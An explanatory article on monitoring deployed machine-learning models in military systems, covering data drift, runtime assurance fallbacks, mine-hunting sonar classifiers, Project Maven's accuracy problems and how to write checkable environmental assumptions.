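# Closed-loop monitoring of AI models in defence systems: drift, environmental assumptions and retraining

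## How a closed monitoring loop works in a military AI system

Closed-loop monitoring means checking a machine-learning model's performance in service against what the job requires, and using the result to restrict, retrain or replace the model. Armed forces particularly need it because engineers train a model on data from certain places, seasons and sensors, and commanders then use it elsewhere. The software still runs and its outputs look normal, but more of them are wrong. Engineers call the cause drift, which is a change after training in the data the model receives or in the relation between those data and the correct answers.

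### A model, its test score and its release

Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but a machine-learning model learns its rules from examples. Developers feed it many inputs, correct it where its output is wrong, and repeat until the errors are few enough. The result is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and testers generally cannot tell what those numbers mean by looking at them. Testers therefore judge a model mostly by trying it on examples.

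One example is an underwater drone that hunts for mines with side-scan sonar. The sonar sends sound sideways across the seabed and builds an image from the echoes, in which an object typically appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it. Kwon, Choi and colleagues explain in *Mine-JEPA* (2026) that mine hunting usually has four stages, which are detection, classification, identification and disposal, and that side-scan sonar matters most in the first two. Detection software picks out objects that stand out from the seabed, called contacts. The drone's classifier, a trained model, then sorts the contacts into mines and harmless objects such as rocks or lost anchors. A diver or a camera later identifies the suspicious ones, and a team destroys any that turn out to be mines.

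Kwon and colleagues tested such classifiers on a public set of 1,170 real sonar images containing 668 labelled objects, 437 of them mine-like and 231 harmless. They trained their models on 80% of the images and kept 10% for the final test. When the task was only to decide between mine and no mine, the models found about 91% of the mine-like objects. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real mines that a model finds with the share of its mine alarms that are correct, was 0.935 out of a possible 1.

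The test set held only 86 small image patches, so a single patch changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. A larger test set would fix that, but not the bigger limitation, which is that the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The score therefore does not measure performance over another seabed or with another sonar.

As a partial remedy, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for an independent test dataset that developers never see, that shares no item with the training data, and that mixes familiar and unfamiliar examples. The dataset is supposed to grow over time, but testers can include only conditions they have thought of and can obtain or simulate.

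Once a model passes its tests, engineers deploy it by installing it on the hardware where it will work and connecting it to the software that supplies its inputs and uses its outputs. The MLOps (machine learning operations) pipeline is the set of tools and procedures for collecting data and for training, testing, releasing, tracking and withdrawing models. For a fleet of mine-hunting drones, it would include a store of labelled sonar images, computers for training, a set of tests that every candidate model must pass, a register of which version is on which vehicle, and a way to load new versions onto the vehicles.

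### Open and closed loops

The idea of closing the loop comes from control engineering. In the standard distinction, set out in a Pearson control textbook, an open-loop controller does not measure the output it controls, while a closed-loop controller measures that output and uses it to compute the next action. O'Reilly's *MPM in the ML Life Cycle*, a book chapter on managing model performance, illustrates open-loop control with a microwave timer, which runs for its set two minutes whatever the temperature of the food. Power steering is closed-loop because sensors feed back what the wheels are doing and the system corrects any difference from what the driver wants.

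Feedback control is much older than electronics. In 1788 James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, already used in windmills, to the steam engine. As the engine sped up, spinning weights swung outward and reduced the flow of steam. By 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of governors, England had more than 75,000 of them, according to University of Illinois course notes. Maxwell wanted to know when a governor is stable, since a badly designed one can make the engine's speed swing back and forth. Machine learning has a similar problem, because retraining a model in response to noise can make it worse.

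A controller acts on an error *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the target value and *y* is the measured value. If a room should be at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 17, the error is 3 and the heating comes on. For the mine classifier, *r* might be a requirement to find 90% of mines. If the true rate has dropped to 84%, the error is 6 percentage points and someone should act.

The difficulty is in measuring *y*. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature, but no instrument on board can measure a classifier's accuracy at sea, because that requires correct answers that nobody on board has. O'Reilly acknowledges that the labels used as the reference in training may not exist for incoming data. Monitoring software then has to rely on a potentially misleading proxy, such as the model's confidence or a change in how the images look.

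Traditional weapons testing is closer to an open loop. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the process the US Air Force has used for about 70 years. A system goes through developmental testing, operational testing and then fielding, and eventually reaches "full operational capability", the milestone at which testing and development are complete. According to the report, this process has served most weapons well but fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data. The traditional loop is not completely open, since crews have always reported faults in their equipment. But those faults, such as a broken pump, are usually easy to notice. When a classifier labels a mine as a rock, its output looks the same as a correct one, so somebody has to look for the error.

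A closed monitoring loop repeats four steps: measuring the model's performance or a proxy for it, comparing the result with the requirement, acting on any shortfall, and measuring again to see whether the action worked.

### A fast loop on the vehicle and a slow one behind it

In practice, two such loops run at once. The fast one runs aboard the drone and takes seconds. It depends on a runtime monitor, software that checks a model, its inputs or its surroundings while the system is in use. When a check fails, the monitor switches the system to a fallback, which is either a simpler, trusted behaviour or a human decision.

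The Department of Defense guidebook describes the usual arrangement, known as runtime assurance. Designers pair a learned model that performs well on average with a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module picks between their outputs in real time. The module might test whether the current input or output lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would flip the answer. The alternative only has to be safe. It need not do everything the learned model does, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental.

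In May 2016 a closed monitoring loop saved a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents the case as a model for supervising learned controllers, although the system was supervising a human pilot.

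The analogy works well for steering but less well for sorting sonar contacts. A computer can work out from height, speed and terrain that an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Similarly, the underwater vehicle in *ReSonAte* (2021), a study of runtime risk, has software that detects a failing thruster and shares the work among the others. The vehicle can also return home or surface. A drone's speed and depth don't show that it has mislabelled a contact, so its monitor has to look for conditions in which wrong labels are likely.

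*Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct way to do that. The software inserts simulated objects into the sonar images that the vehicle has just collected, runs the recognition model on them and counts how many objects the model finds. Each image takes between half a second and a minute. This produces a map of where the model does badly, and the vehicle goes back over those areas at the end of the mission. The paper illustrates the mapping on a simulated mission, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is workable than that it helps find mines.

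The slow loop runs through the MLOps pipeline and changes the model. According to the National Academies committee, the vehicle must record its sensor data and the model's behaviour, and send both back in a form that a training system can use. Engineers then retrain the model on the new observations and test it under both old and new conditions before releasing it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that test teams and facilities that a programme would normally run down after fielding will need continued funding.

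Retraining and updating the models on US Navy underwater drones could take up to six months, according to Latent AI, one of the companies the Navy hired to shorten the process under Project AMMO.

Some researchers have tried to join the two loops. In Phan, Grosu and colleagues' *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a backup controller takes over when a neural network is about to do something unsafe. The network retrains while the system is running, and control can then return to it. This suits a ground rover, one of the paper's case studies, but is hard to reconcile with military approval because a model that changes during a mission is no longer the one that was tested.

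### One contact, both loops

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the navy requires the drone to find at least 90% of mines, and its classifier found 92% in tests on flat sand. The drone is now surveying a channel where weed covers part of the bottom. Its sonar picks up an object about a metre across, half hidden in the weed, and the classifier labels it harmless with a confidence of 0.95.

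The runtime monitor has been comparing the seabed with the training images, and this patch resembles none of them. The label may still be right, but the classifier has left its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which testers have shown it to work. Within seconds the software withdraws the "harmless" label and marks the contact as unresolved. Guerneve and colleagues found that how difficult a piece of seabed looks depends on the direction of view, so the drone later crosses the spot again at right angles to its first pass. The second image is no clearer. The contact goes to a human analyst, and ships avoid the patch until someone has decided. This completes the fast loop, but the classifier still performs as poorly on weed as it did before.

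The slow loop starts when the drone returns to its ship. The crew copy the images, the classifier's outputs, the monitor's alarms and the model's version number. A few days later, a diver finds that a contact is a mine overgrown with weed, so engineers can label it correctly. They combine it with other contacts from weedy seabeds, retrain the classifier and test the new version on both weed and sand, in case improving accuracy on one has reduced it on the other. Officials approve the new version, the crew install it, and the engineers widen the monitor's limits to match. Results from the next survey show whether the changes helped.

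An example shows what each loop contributes. Say that 75 of every 100 mines in the channel lie on sand and 25 in weed, and that the classifier finds 92% of those on sand and 60% of those in weed. It finds 69 plus 15, or 84 in total, which is below the requirement. The fast loop sends every contact in the weed to human analysts. If they catch 23 of the 25 mines there, the total rises to 92. This takes more of the analysts' time, because they must also examine every rock in the weed. Cmdr. Herman Lammers, who directs NATO's mine warfare centre, said in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that more detected objects mean more time to classify them properly. If retraining then raises the classifier's rate in weed to 88%, it finds 22 of those 25 mines and 91 overall, and the analysts can go back to other work. The loop delay is the period from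 the first survey of the weed to the arrival of the new version, and the fallback to human analysts must continue until it ends.

### What makes defence different

An online shop's monitoring loop has far better information, because the shop learns within minutes whether a customer clicked on what its model recommended. Even in civilian use, though, the right answers are often missing while a model is running, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. In mine hunting they come late or never, and unevenly. Divers investigate contacts that the classifier calls mines, but few people go back to look at a "rock", so the most dangerous errors, mines classified as rocks, are the least likely to be recorded. Lammers says that mines lying completely under the seabed can be classified but not identified.

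Many commercial MLOps products are designed for a constant, fast connection to the systems they support. The National Academies committee found that most Air Force operating environments lack such a connection, especially in a conflict. Communicating with an underwater drone is difficult even in peacetime, because radio barely travels through seawater and a sound signal can give away the drone's position. The drone may have to store its data until it returns.

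Secrecy limits who can work on the data. Navy SBIR's research call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* places the technology under export-control rules and requires bidders to disclose any foreign nationals they propose to use. Rules like these reduce the number of people who can label images or check a result, and help explain why academic work relies on public collections as small as the one Kwon and colleagues used.

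Opponents also change conditions deliberately. A minelayer can choose the mine casing or stretch of seabed that the classifier handles worst. Alex Campbell, the Navy's lead at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, spoke of "constantly changing adversary tactics and adversary capabilities" in remarks that Latent AI published. Naval mines are a current threat. Tom's Hardware reported in *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* that Iran has mined the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States this year.

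Finally, errors can kill people, as when a missed mine sinks a ship. The National Academies committee also raised the case of a mislabelled object that influences a decision about what to attack. For systems that can lead to lethal effects, the committee agreed with Pentagon testers that every substantive update needs an operational test before it reaches the field, which adds to the loop delay.

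## What performance drift is and when it does harm

The data a military model receives change constantly. If a storm moves the sand or the survey shifts two miles up the coast, for example, the sonar images look a little different from those in the training set. Updates to the model are slow, so engineers cannot retrain it after every change. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting such changes, points out that they are often harmless in practice. Engineers therefore need to identify the ones that make the model perform worse.

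### Three kinds of drift

In statistical terms, drift is a difference between the joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) in the field and the one in the training data, where *X* is the input and *Y* is the correct answer. For the mine-hunting drone, *X* is the sonar image of a contact and *Y* is either "mine" or "harmless", so P(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of each combination of image and answer.

There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

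P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) × P(*X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) × P(*Y*)

The bar means "given", so P(*Y* | *X*) is the chance that a contact is a mine, given its image. P(*X* | *Y*) describes how mines and harmless objects each look on the sonar. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks machine-learning data, defines each kind of drift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

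In input drift, P(*X*) changes but P(*Y* | *X*) does not. For example, a drone's classifier may be trained mostly on images of sandy seabed and then used off a rocky coast. An expert would label any given image as before, but the classifier now receives many images of a kind that was rare in training. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which describes a dataset of sonar images from real surveys, reports that the type of seabed alters how strongly a target reflects sound and how sharp its outline looks.

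In label shift, P(*Y*) changes and P(*X* | *Y*) does not. The drone moves from a minefield to a channel that the navy has mostly cleared. Mines and rocks look the same as before, but far fewer of the contacts are mines.

Concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). For example, if an enemy starts laying mines in casings shaped like the local boulders, an image that used to indicate a rock will now sometimes indicate a mine. A change in how objects are classified can have the same effect. If the navy decides that old practice mines count as harmless, the correct label for their images changes even though nothing on the seabed has moved.

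The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest, because label shift can also change P(*Y* | *X*). Suppose an image is equally typical of mines and rocks. If 10% of all contacts are mines, this contact has a 10% chance of being one, and if the share drops to 1%, so does the chance. It still helps to reserve "concept drift" for cases where the objects or the definitions have changed, because a new class balance is easier to correct. DataEval suggests rebalancing the training data or adjusting the model's alarm threshold.

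Real changes also tend to occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens*, a study of how models age. For example, the next channel may be rockier than the last and also hold fewer mines. A drop in accuracy does not show which kind of drift caused it. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give hospitals this warning in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, on behalf of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. To find the cause, somebody has to look at the images and check a sample of the labels.

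### Speed, and who causes the change

Sudden drift happens between one day and the next. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system whose rate of calling women back for further tests tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment. The AI model had not changed. New sonar firmware or shipping the drone to another sea could cause similarly sudden drift in a mine classifier.

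Gradual drift is harder to notice. As a sonar ages or marine growth builds up on it, each day's images look like the previous day's, and only a comparison with the original training data shows how much they have changed.

Recurring drift comes and goes. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of object detection in underwater images, lists season, weather and depth among the causes of variation because they affect cloudiness, light and plankton. Seaweed that covers a channel in August may be gone by February, so engineers who retrain a model on summer images should keep the winter ones too.

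All of these can happen unintentionally, but a minelayer can also cause drift on purpose by exploiting the classifier's weak spots. To find them, the minelayer only needs to notice which mines the other side fails to clear. Average accuracy over natural conditions then predicts future performance poorly. The minelayer can also respond to the repair, so retraining may set off the next round of drift.

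### The same classifier on a different seabed

Suppose that a classifier labels 95% of contacts correctly on sand and 70% on rock. In the test set, 90% of contacts lay on sand and 10% on rock, so its accuracy was:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

The navy then sends the drone to a coast where 40% of contacts lie on sand and 60% on rock:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The model is unchanged and is as accurate on each type of seabed as before, but the mix of seabeds has changed. If the job requires 90% accuracy, the classifier passes wherever at least 80% of contacts lie on sand. A move from 90% sand to 85% is therefore drift, but it does no harm. This assumes that the new coast's rocks resemble those in the test set. If they don't, even the 70% accuracy figure for rock is a guess.

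Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove a general version of this calculation. For each kind of contact, let *r* be its probability in the field divided by its probability in the old data. Let *error* be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then:

fall in accuracy = average over the old data of (*r* − 1) × *error*

Contacts that the model labels correctly add nothing to the sum, however common they become. In the example, contacts on sand become 0.44 times as common and contacts on rock six times as common. Errors on sand made up 4.5% of the old test set (5% of the 90%), and errors on rock made up 3% (30% of the 10%). The change on sand therefore raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the change on rock lowers it by 15. The net fall is 12.5 points, which matches the direct calculation.

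Whether a change does harm depends on whether it moves contacts towards the cases that the model gets wrong. The overall size of the change sets only a loose upper limit on the damage. Natural drift can move contacts towards or away from those cases, but a well-informed minelayer always moves them towards the errors. The formula works only if everything in the field had some chance of appearing in the old data, so it does not cover a completely new type of mine.

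### When mines become rarer

Label shift can change how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of mines (its recall) and wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of harmless objects (its false-positive rate). The table shows the results of sorting 10,000 contacts in two channels.

| | 10% of contacts are mines | 1% of contacts are mines |
|---|---|---|
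| Mines present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mines found | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

If *p* is the share of contacts that are mines, the share of alarms that are real is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). In the first channel, analysts get one false alarm for every two mines detected. In the second, they get more than five for every mine detected. Accuracy is slightly higher in the second channel because a larger share of contacts is harmless, and the classifier is right about 95% of harmless objects but only 90% of mines. Anyone monitoring accuracy alone would therefore conclude that performance had improved.

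Whether this drift is harmful depends on what the navy requires. If the classifier only has to find 90% of mines, the drift does no harm, and the analysts have less to do because the total number of alarms falls from 1,350 to 585. But if the navy sends a diver to every alarm and limits the number of wasted dives per mine, the classifier now fails. People who find nothing behind five alarms out of six may also stop taking them seriously.

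The 1% in this example is, if anything, high. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) uses 500,000 image patches from three regions of seabed. One dataset, used to check for overfitting, had 159 non-targets for every target. For the main experiments, the data was evened out to about 30 non-targets for every 7 targets. With the classifier in the table, 81% of alarms would be real on the evened-out mix and 10% on the 159-to-1 mix. Evening out the data is sensible for training, but any score that counts false alarms, including the F1 score, depends on the mix of the test data as well as on the model, and a commander needs the figure for the mix at sea.

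### Where harm begins

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn these intuitions into a rule. They measure a model's risk *R*, meaning its average loss, which could be the share of contacts it mislabels. A change is harmful if:

*R*(field) > *R*(test) + *ε*

Here *ε* is a tolerance the user picks in advance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the move to the rocky coast is harmful, since the error rate rises from 7.5% to 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow warnings at a fixed limit, such as when accuracy drops below 80%.

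The two rules can give different results. A model that drops from 99% in testing to 93% in the field exceeds a five-point tolerance but still meets a requirement of 90%. One that drops from 91% to 89% is within the tolerance but fails the requirement. For a weapon or a mine hunter, the fixed requirement makes more sense because the mission determines it. Drift is therefore harmful when it pushes performance below the level the mission requires.

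Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that, for raising alarms, whether drift is harmful matters more than whether it is input drift or label shift. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) likewise defines harm by the model's errors, whichever distribution has changed. This view is right for alarms, but the kind of drift still matters afterwards, when engineers choose a remedy. It also matters to anyone who lacks correct answers and must rely on statistical tests of the inputs.

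### Cases that test the definition

A large change in the inputs may do no harm. Nguyen and colleagues gave a model records of emergency hospital admissions and then tested it on planned ones. Nearly every recorded variable had a different distribution, yet the model's accuracy rose by 2.34 percentage points. When they moved a forest classifier from land at 2,000–2,500 metres to land above 3,000 metres, its accuracy fell by 83.5 points. Their drift detector reacted strongly to both changes. A mine hunter might encounter harmless drift when moving from rippled sand to smooth mud, where the images look unfamiliar but objects stand out more clearly. This change counts as drift by the definition, but the right response may be to leave the model unchanged.

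A new mine that looks like a familiar rock is the opposite case. The images can have the same distribution as before, and the classifier can go on labelling them harmless with a confidence of 0.95. DataEval acknowledges that monitoring a model's uncertainty misses changes when the model is confidently wrong. Retraining may not help much either. If 20 of 1,000 contacts with this appearance are now mines, "harmless" is still the most accurate label for all of them, because it is right 98% of the time. To catch the 20 mines, the navy must treat a missed mine as much worse than a false alarm and inspect all 1,000 contacts, including the 980 rocks.

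It could instead add a sensor that can tell the two apart, such as a camera. This would also change the kind of drift, which depends partly on what the system records. If *X* includes only the sonar image, the same input now has a different answer, which is concept drift. If *X* also includes a camera image in which the new mine looks unlike any rock, the mine is an unfamiliar input, which is input drift.

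Finally, the mission may change. A classifier finds 92% of mines and the navy requires 90%. Then a troopship needs to use the channel, so the navy raises the requirement to 95%. The model is no longer good enough, but it has not drifted, because neither the images nor the right answers have changed. In control terms, the target *r* has moved but the measured value *y* has not. A rule based on a tolerance around the test score would never raise a warning, while a fixed limit would do so once someone updated it. The remedy may well be the same as for drift, including a fallback to human analysts. Recording the two separately is still useful, because engineers who search the sonar data for the cause will find nothing. Usage varies, and Rotalinti and colleagues count a deliberate change to a model's decision threshold as concept drift.

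### How quickly models get worse

Satellite images provide some of the best public evidence on decay over time. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) trained models to recognise what a piece of land is used for, such as an airport or a hospital, and tested them on images from later years. A model with standard training scored 31.9% on images from its own period and 25.7% on later ones, a loss of about a fifth of its accuracy. A model that was updated year by year and then left unchanged took 5.1 years on average to drop below 60% of the accuracy of a freshly trained one. That threshold is very lenient, since an old mine classifier would pass with 54% if a fresh one scored 90%.

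The comparison with a fresh model is the most useful part of the study, because later data may be harder. Iovine and colleagues also trained models to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1930 and 2013. Around 1970, one model was 99% accurate on portraits from its own period and 77% accurate on those from the years that followed. The lower figure was about 90% of the accuracy of fresh models, which implies that fresh models were only about 86% accurate. More than half of the apparent decay therefore came from harder pictures, and retraining could not have recovered it.

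The gap between old and updated models can keep growing. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a model trained once, in January 2012, falling further and further behind one updated every month. Choosing the model with the best test score may make this worse. Holzinger and Colletti compared many designs on portraits and text spanning up to a century, and the designs that were most accurate at first tended to lose accuracy fastest. These designs relied on fine local details, which often change most over time. Models that reused general features learned from much larger datasets started out less accurate but declined more slowly.

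None of these studies followed a military model through its service life. The evidence closest to defence mostly concerns models used in a new place, where performance can fall much more steeply. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 versions of object detectors to spot replicas of two types of anti-personnel mine lying on the ground in Italy, then tested them on images from the United States, where the slopes, camera angles and some of the replicas also differed. All 35 got worse. YOLOv12-Small, the best performer in Italy, found 85% of the mines there and 40% in the United States. RF-DETR-Large, a much larger and slower detector, fell from 81% to 68%. An earlier mine detector cited in the paper fell from 99.3% accuracy on partly familiar scenes to 71.5% on entirely new ones.

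These figures do not convert into a yearly rate, and the tasks are too different for a strict comparison with the satellite study. Still, they suggest that a navy should worry at least as much about where it will use a model as about how old the model is.

Lekhak and colleagues also found that some apparent drift came from a labelling error. In the original version of the dataset, someone had swapped the numbers for the two mine types in the American images. Correcting this alone raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images from 10% to 35%, on a standard measure that combines missed mines and false alarms. A team that trusted the 10% figure would have wrongly attributed the effect of its own labelling error to the new terrain.

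Detecting small drones with thermal cameras presents similar problems. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors from the YOLO family across public datasets, and even the best combinations of detector and dataset missed more than 40% of the drones. The make-up of the training data mattered more than the choice of detector, but the study compared only closely related detectors. Lekhak and colleagues saw large differences between less similar designs. Some misses would probably happen anywhere because the targets are tiny. Others depend on the background and on thermal crossover, the time of day when a drone and the scene behind it give off about the same amount of heat and the drone disappears from the image.

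## Stating and checking assumptions about the environment

An environmental assumption is a condition of the surroundings, sensor or opponent on which a model's tested performance depends. For a thermal drone detector, one such assumption is that nobody uses it during thermal crossover. Crossover happens at roughly predictable times of day, so engineers can write down in advance when the detector will be unreliable. Together, a model's assumptions describe its operating envelope, which aviation and car engineers call the operational design domain.

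A drift statistic measures how far incoming data have moved from the training data. Software can compute it only once the data arrive, and a high value does not show what changed in the world. An assumption describes a physical condition, such as a seabed of sand or mud, and engineers write it down before fielding the system. A navy can check that condition against a chart before the drone leaves the ship. During the survey, it can check again with an instrument that the model does not use, so that a sonar fault cannot corrupt both the classifier's input and the check.

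Drift statistics and checks on written assumptions each catch problems that the other misses. If a firmware update sharpens every sonar image, a drift statistic will probably jump, but the written assumptions will all still hold because none of them covers firmware. If the drone speeds up for ten seconds as it passes a mine, too few images change to affect a statistic for the whole survey, but the speed sensor registers the change at once.

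### Unstated assumptions in the Air Force and Project Maven

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

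The 90% is not an accuracy that testers had measured earlier. The 25% came from a test, although Military Times repeated it in 2026 as accuracy in "real conditions". Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change caused the poor result.

The program's confidence did not reveal the problem, but checking each image against a written limit on viewing angle would have caught it, without anyone knowing the right answers. Software can calculate the angle from the aircraft's position and the direction of its sensor, both of which the navigation system records. If the limit had been 20 to 50 degrees below the horizontal, for example, every image in the second set would have fallen outside it.

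Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had similar problems in service. The name now covers several things, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many data feeds. The accuracy figures below are for target recognition.

York's Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024) reports the best-known figures, which came from Bloomberg that year. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the model and how much from tanks being harder for anyone to see.

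Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has since published a book on the project, told The Wire China that developers had trained the early algorithms largely on drone footage of the Middle East. She said accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

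Engineers could have checked for snow with a weather forecast and for green terrain in the Philippines with a map. But no separate instrument can detect whether a tank still has its turret, so they could only have written down the assumption that tanks are intact and tested the algorithms on wrecks.

Scores recovered after the US military gathered new satellite images and had the companies retrain their algorithms. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says this happened overnight, but Manson told The Wire China that it took time. Both could be true if one round of retraining took a night and recovery took many rounds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, dates the frequent sharing of possible targets with Ukraine to May 2022, more than two months after the invasion began.

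Since then the US military has extended Maven to all its combatant commands, but little public evidence shows how accurate it has become. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said that a team of 20 had used it to match a targeting cell of 2,000 people from 2003 (Breaking Defense, 2025). His comparison covers staffing and efficiency, not errors. Manson reports that accuracy in recognising Chinese ships is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite a large effort to collect images that began in 2023. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

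The agency now has many models because it can tailor them to different situations, Whitworth told GovCIO Media in *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Tailoring models is a sensible response to the collapse in Ukraine, but it makes written assumptions more important, since somebody has to know which model suits which situation. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has created a standard model card, a document that describes a model, which would be a natural place to record these assumptions.

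### From "coastal water" to limits that a sensor can check

An assumption such as "works in coastal water" is too vague to check. According to a US Navy SBIR research call, developers built the current recognition software for a uniform seabed with little marine life. It performs worse near the coast, where the seabed varies and the software cannot distinguish targets from the clutter that marine life creates. The call gives no numerical limits for seabed variation or marine life, so a mission planner could not use it to decide whether to send the drone.

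The table shows how a navy might write the assumptions for its mine-hunting drone. The limits are invented. Real limits would come from tests that vary one condition at a time until performance falls below the requirement, with a margin for error in the instrument that measures the condition.

| Condition | Limit | Sensor | Owner | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed type | Rock or weed on less than 5% of the last 100 metres | Downward echo sounder, compared with the chart | Survey officer | Withdraw "harmless" labels and send contacts to an analyst |
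| Clutter | At most 30 contacts per hectare, no dense fish | Contact count and a fish-finding echo sounder | Head sonar analyst | Survey again at another time of day |
| Turbidity | Below 5 turbidity units | Optical turbidity meter | Diving officer | Ignore the camera's result and keep the contact unresolved |
| Sensor angle | Sonar 4–8 metres above the seabed, tilted less than 5 degrees | Altimeter and motion sensor | Vehicle engineer | Correct the height and repeat the strip |
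| Speed | At most 2 metres per second over the seabed | Doppler velocity log | Mission planner | Slow down and repeat the strip |

The owner is the person responsible for the limit and able to change it. If that column has no name in it, the limit tends to stay at the value the first engineer set, even after the navy has changed the sonar.

Basic physics provides a first estimate for some of these limits. Take speed. A sonar that looks 75 metres to each side has to wait for the echo from that distance before it sends another pulse. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so the wait is:

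2 × 75 / 1,500 = 0.1 seconds

The sonar can send ten pulses a second. At 2 metres per second the drone moves 20 centimetres between pulses, and an object a metre long appears in about five lines of the image. At 4 metres per second it appears in two or three. If tests show that the classifier needs five lines, the speed limit is 2 metres per second. If an operator sets the range to 150 metres, the wait between pulses doubles and the limit drops to 1 metre per second, so the written assumption has to include the range setting.

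The limit on height works through the shadow that an object casts on the sonar image. On a flat seabed, with *t* for the object's height, *x* for its horizontal distance from the sonar and *h* for the sonar's height:

shadow length = *t* × *x* / (*h* − *t*)

An object half a metre tall and 40 metres away casts a shadow 5.7 metres long when the sonar is 4 metres above the seabed, and 2.7 metres long when it is 8 metres above. A classifier trained on long shadows may do badly with short ones. A sloping seabed also changes the angle at which the sonar beam meets it. The drone's altimeter measures height directly below the drone, so it won't measure the slope 40 metres to the side.

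Turbidity, or cloudiness, affects a camera much more than a sonar. The table includes it because the Navy call asks for recognition from optical and magnetic sensors as well as acoustic ones. If turbidity exceeds its limit, the system should stop using the camera's result but keep the sonar classifier running. Clutter is harder to check independently, because the contact count comes from the same sonar as the classifier's images. If the sonar becomes less sensitive, the seabed will appear less cluttered than it is. The fish-finding echo sounder offers some protection against this error, but not where the seabed is littered with scrap metal.

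Developers can check some assumptions without measurement. When a bidder asked whether the Navy expected its sensors to change, officials replied that the sensors probably would change, but that they did not expect the algorithm to work on data unlike its training data. The drone's software can read the sonar's model number at start-up and block any classifier trained for a different sonar.

### Runtime assurance in NASA's centreline study

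Runtime assurance enforces written limits while a system is running. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced flight controllers, until engineers can prove what a neural network will do. The relevant aviation standard, ASTM F3269, treats a learned component's output as untrusted even if its inputs are sound. The component's monitor is conventional software with its own certification.

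*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by Yuning He of NASA and Johann Schumann (2024), uses a flight simulator example in which an uncrewed aircraft rolls down a runway with a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A simple controller then steers the aircraft.

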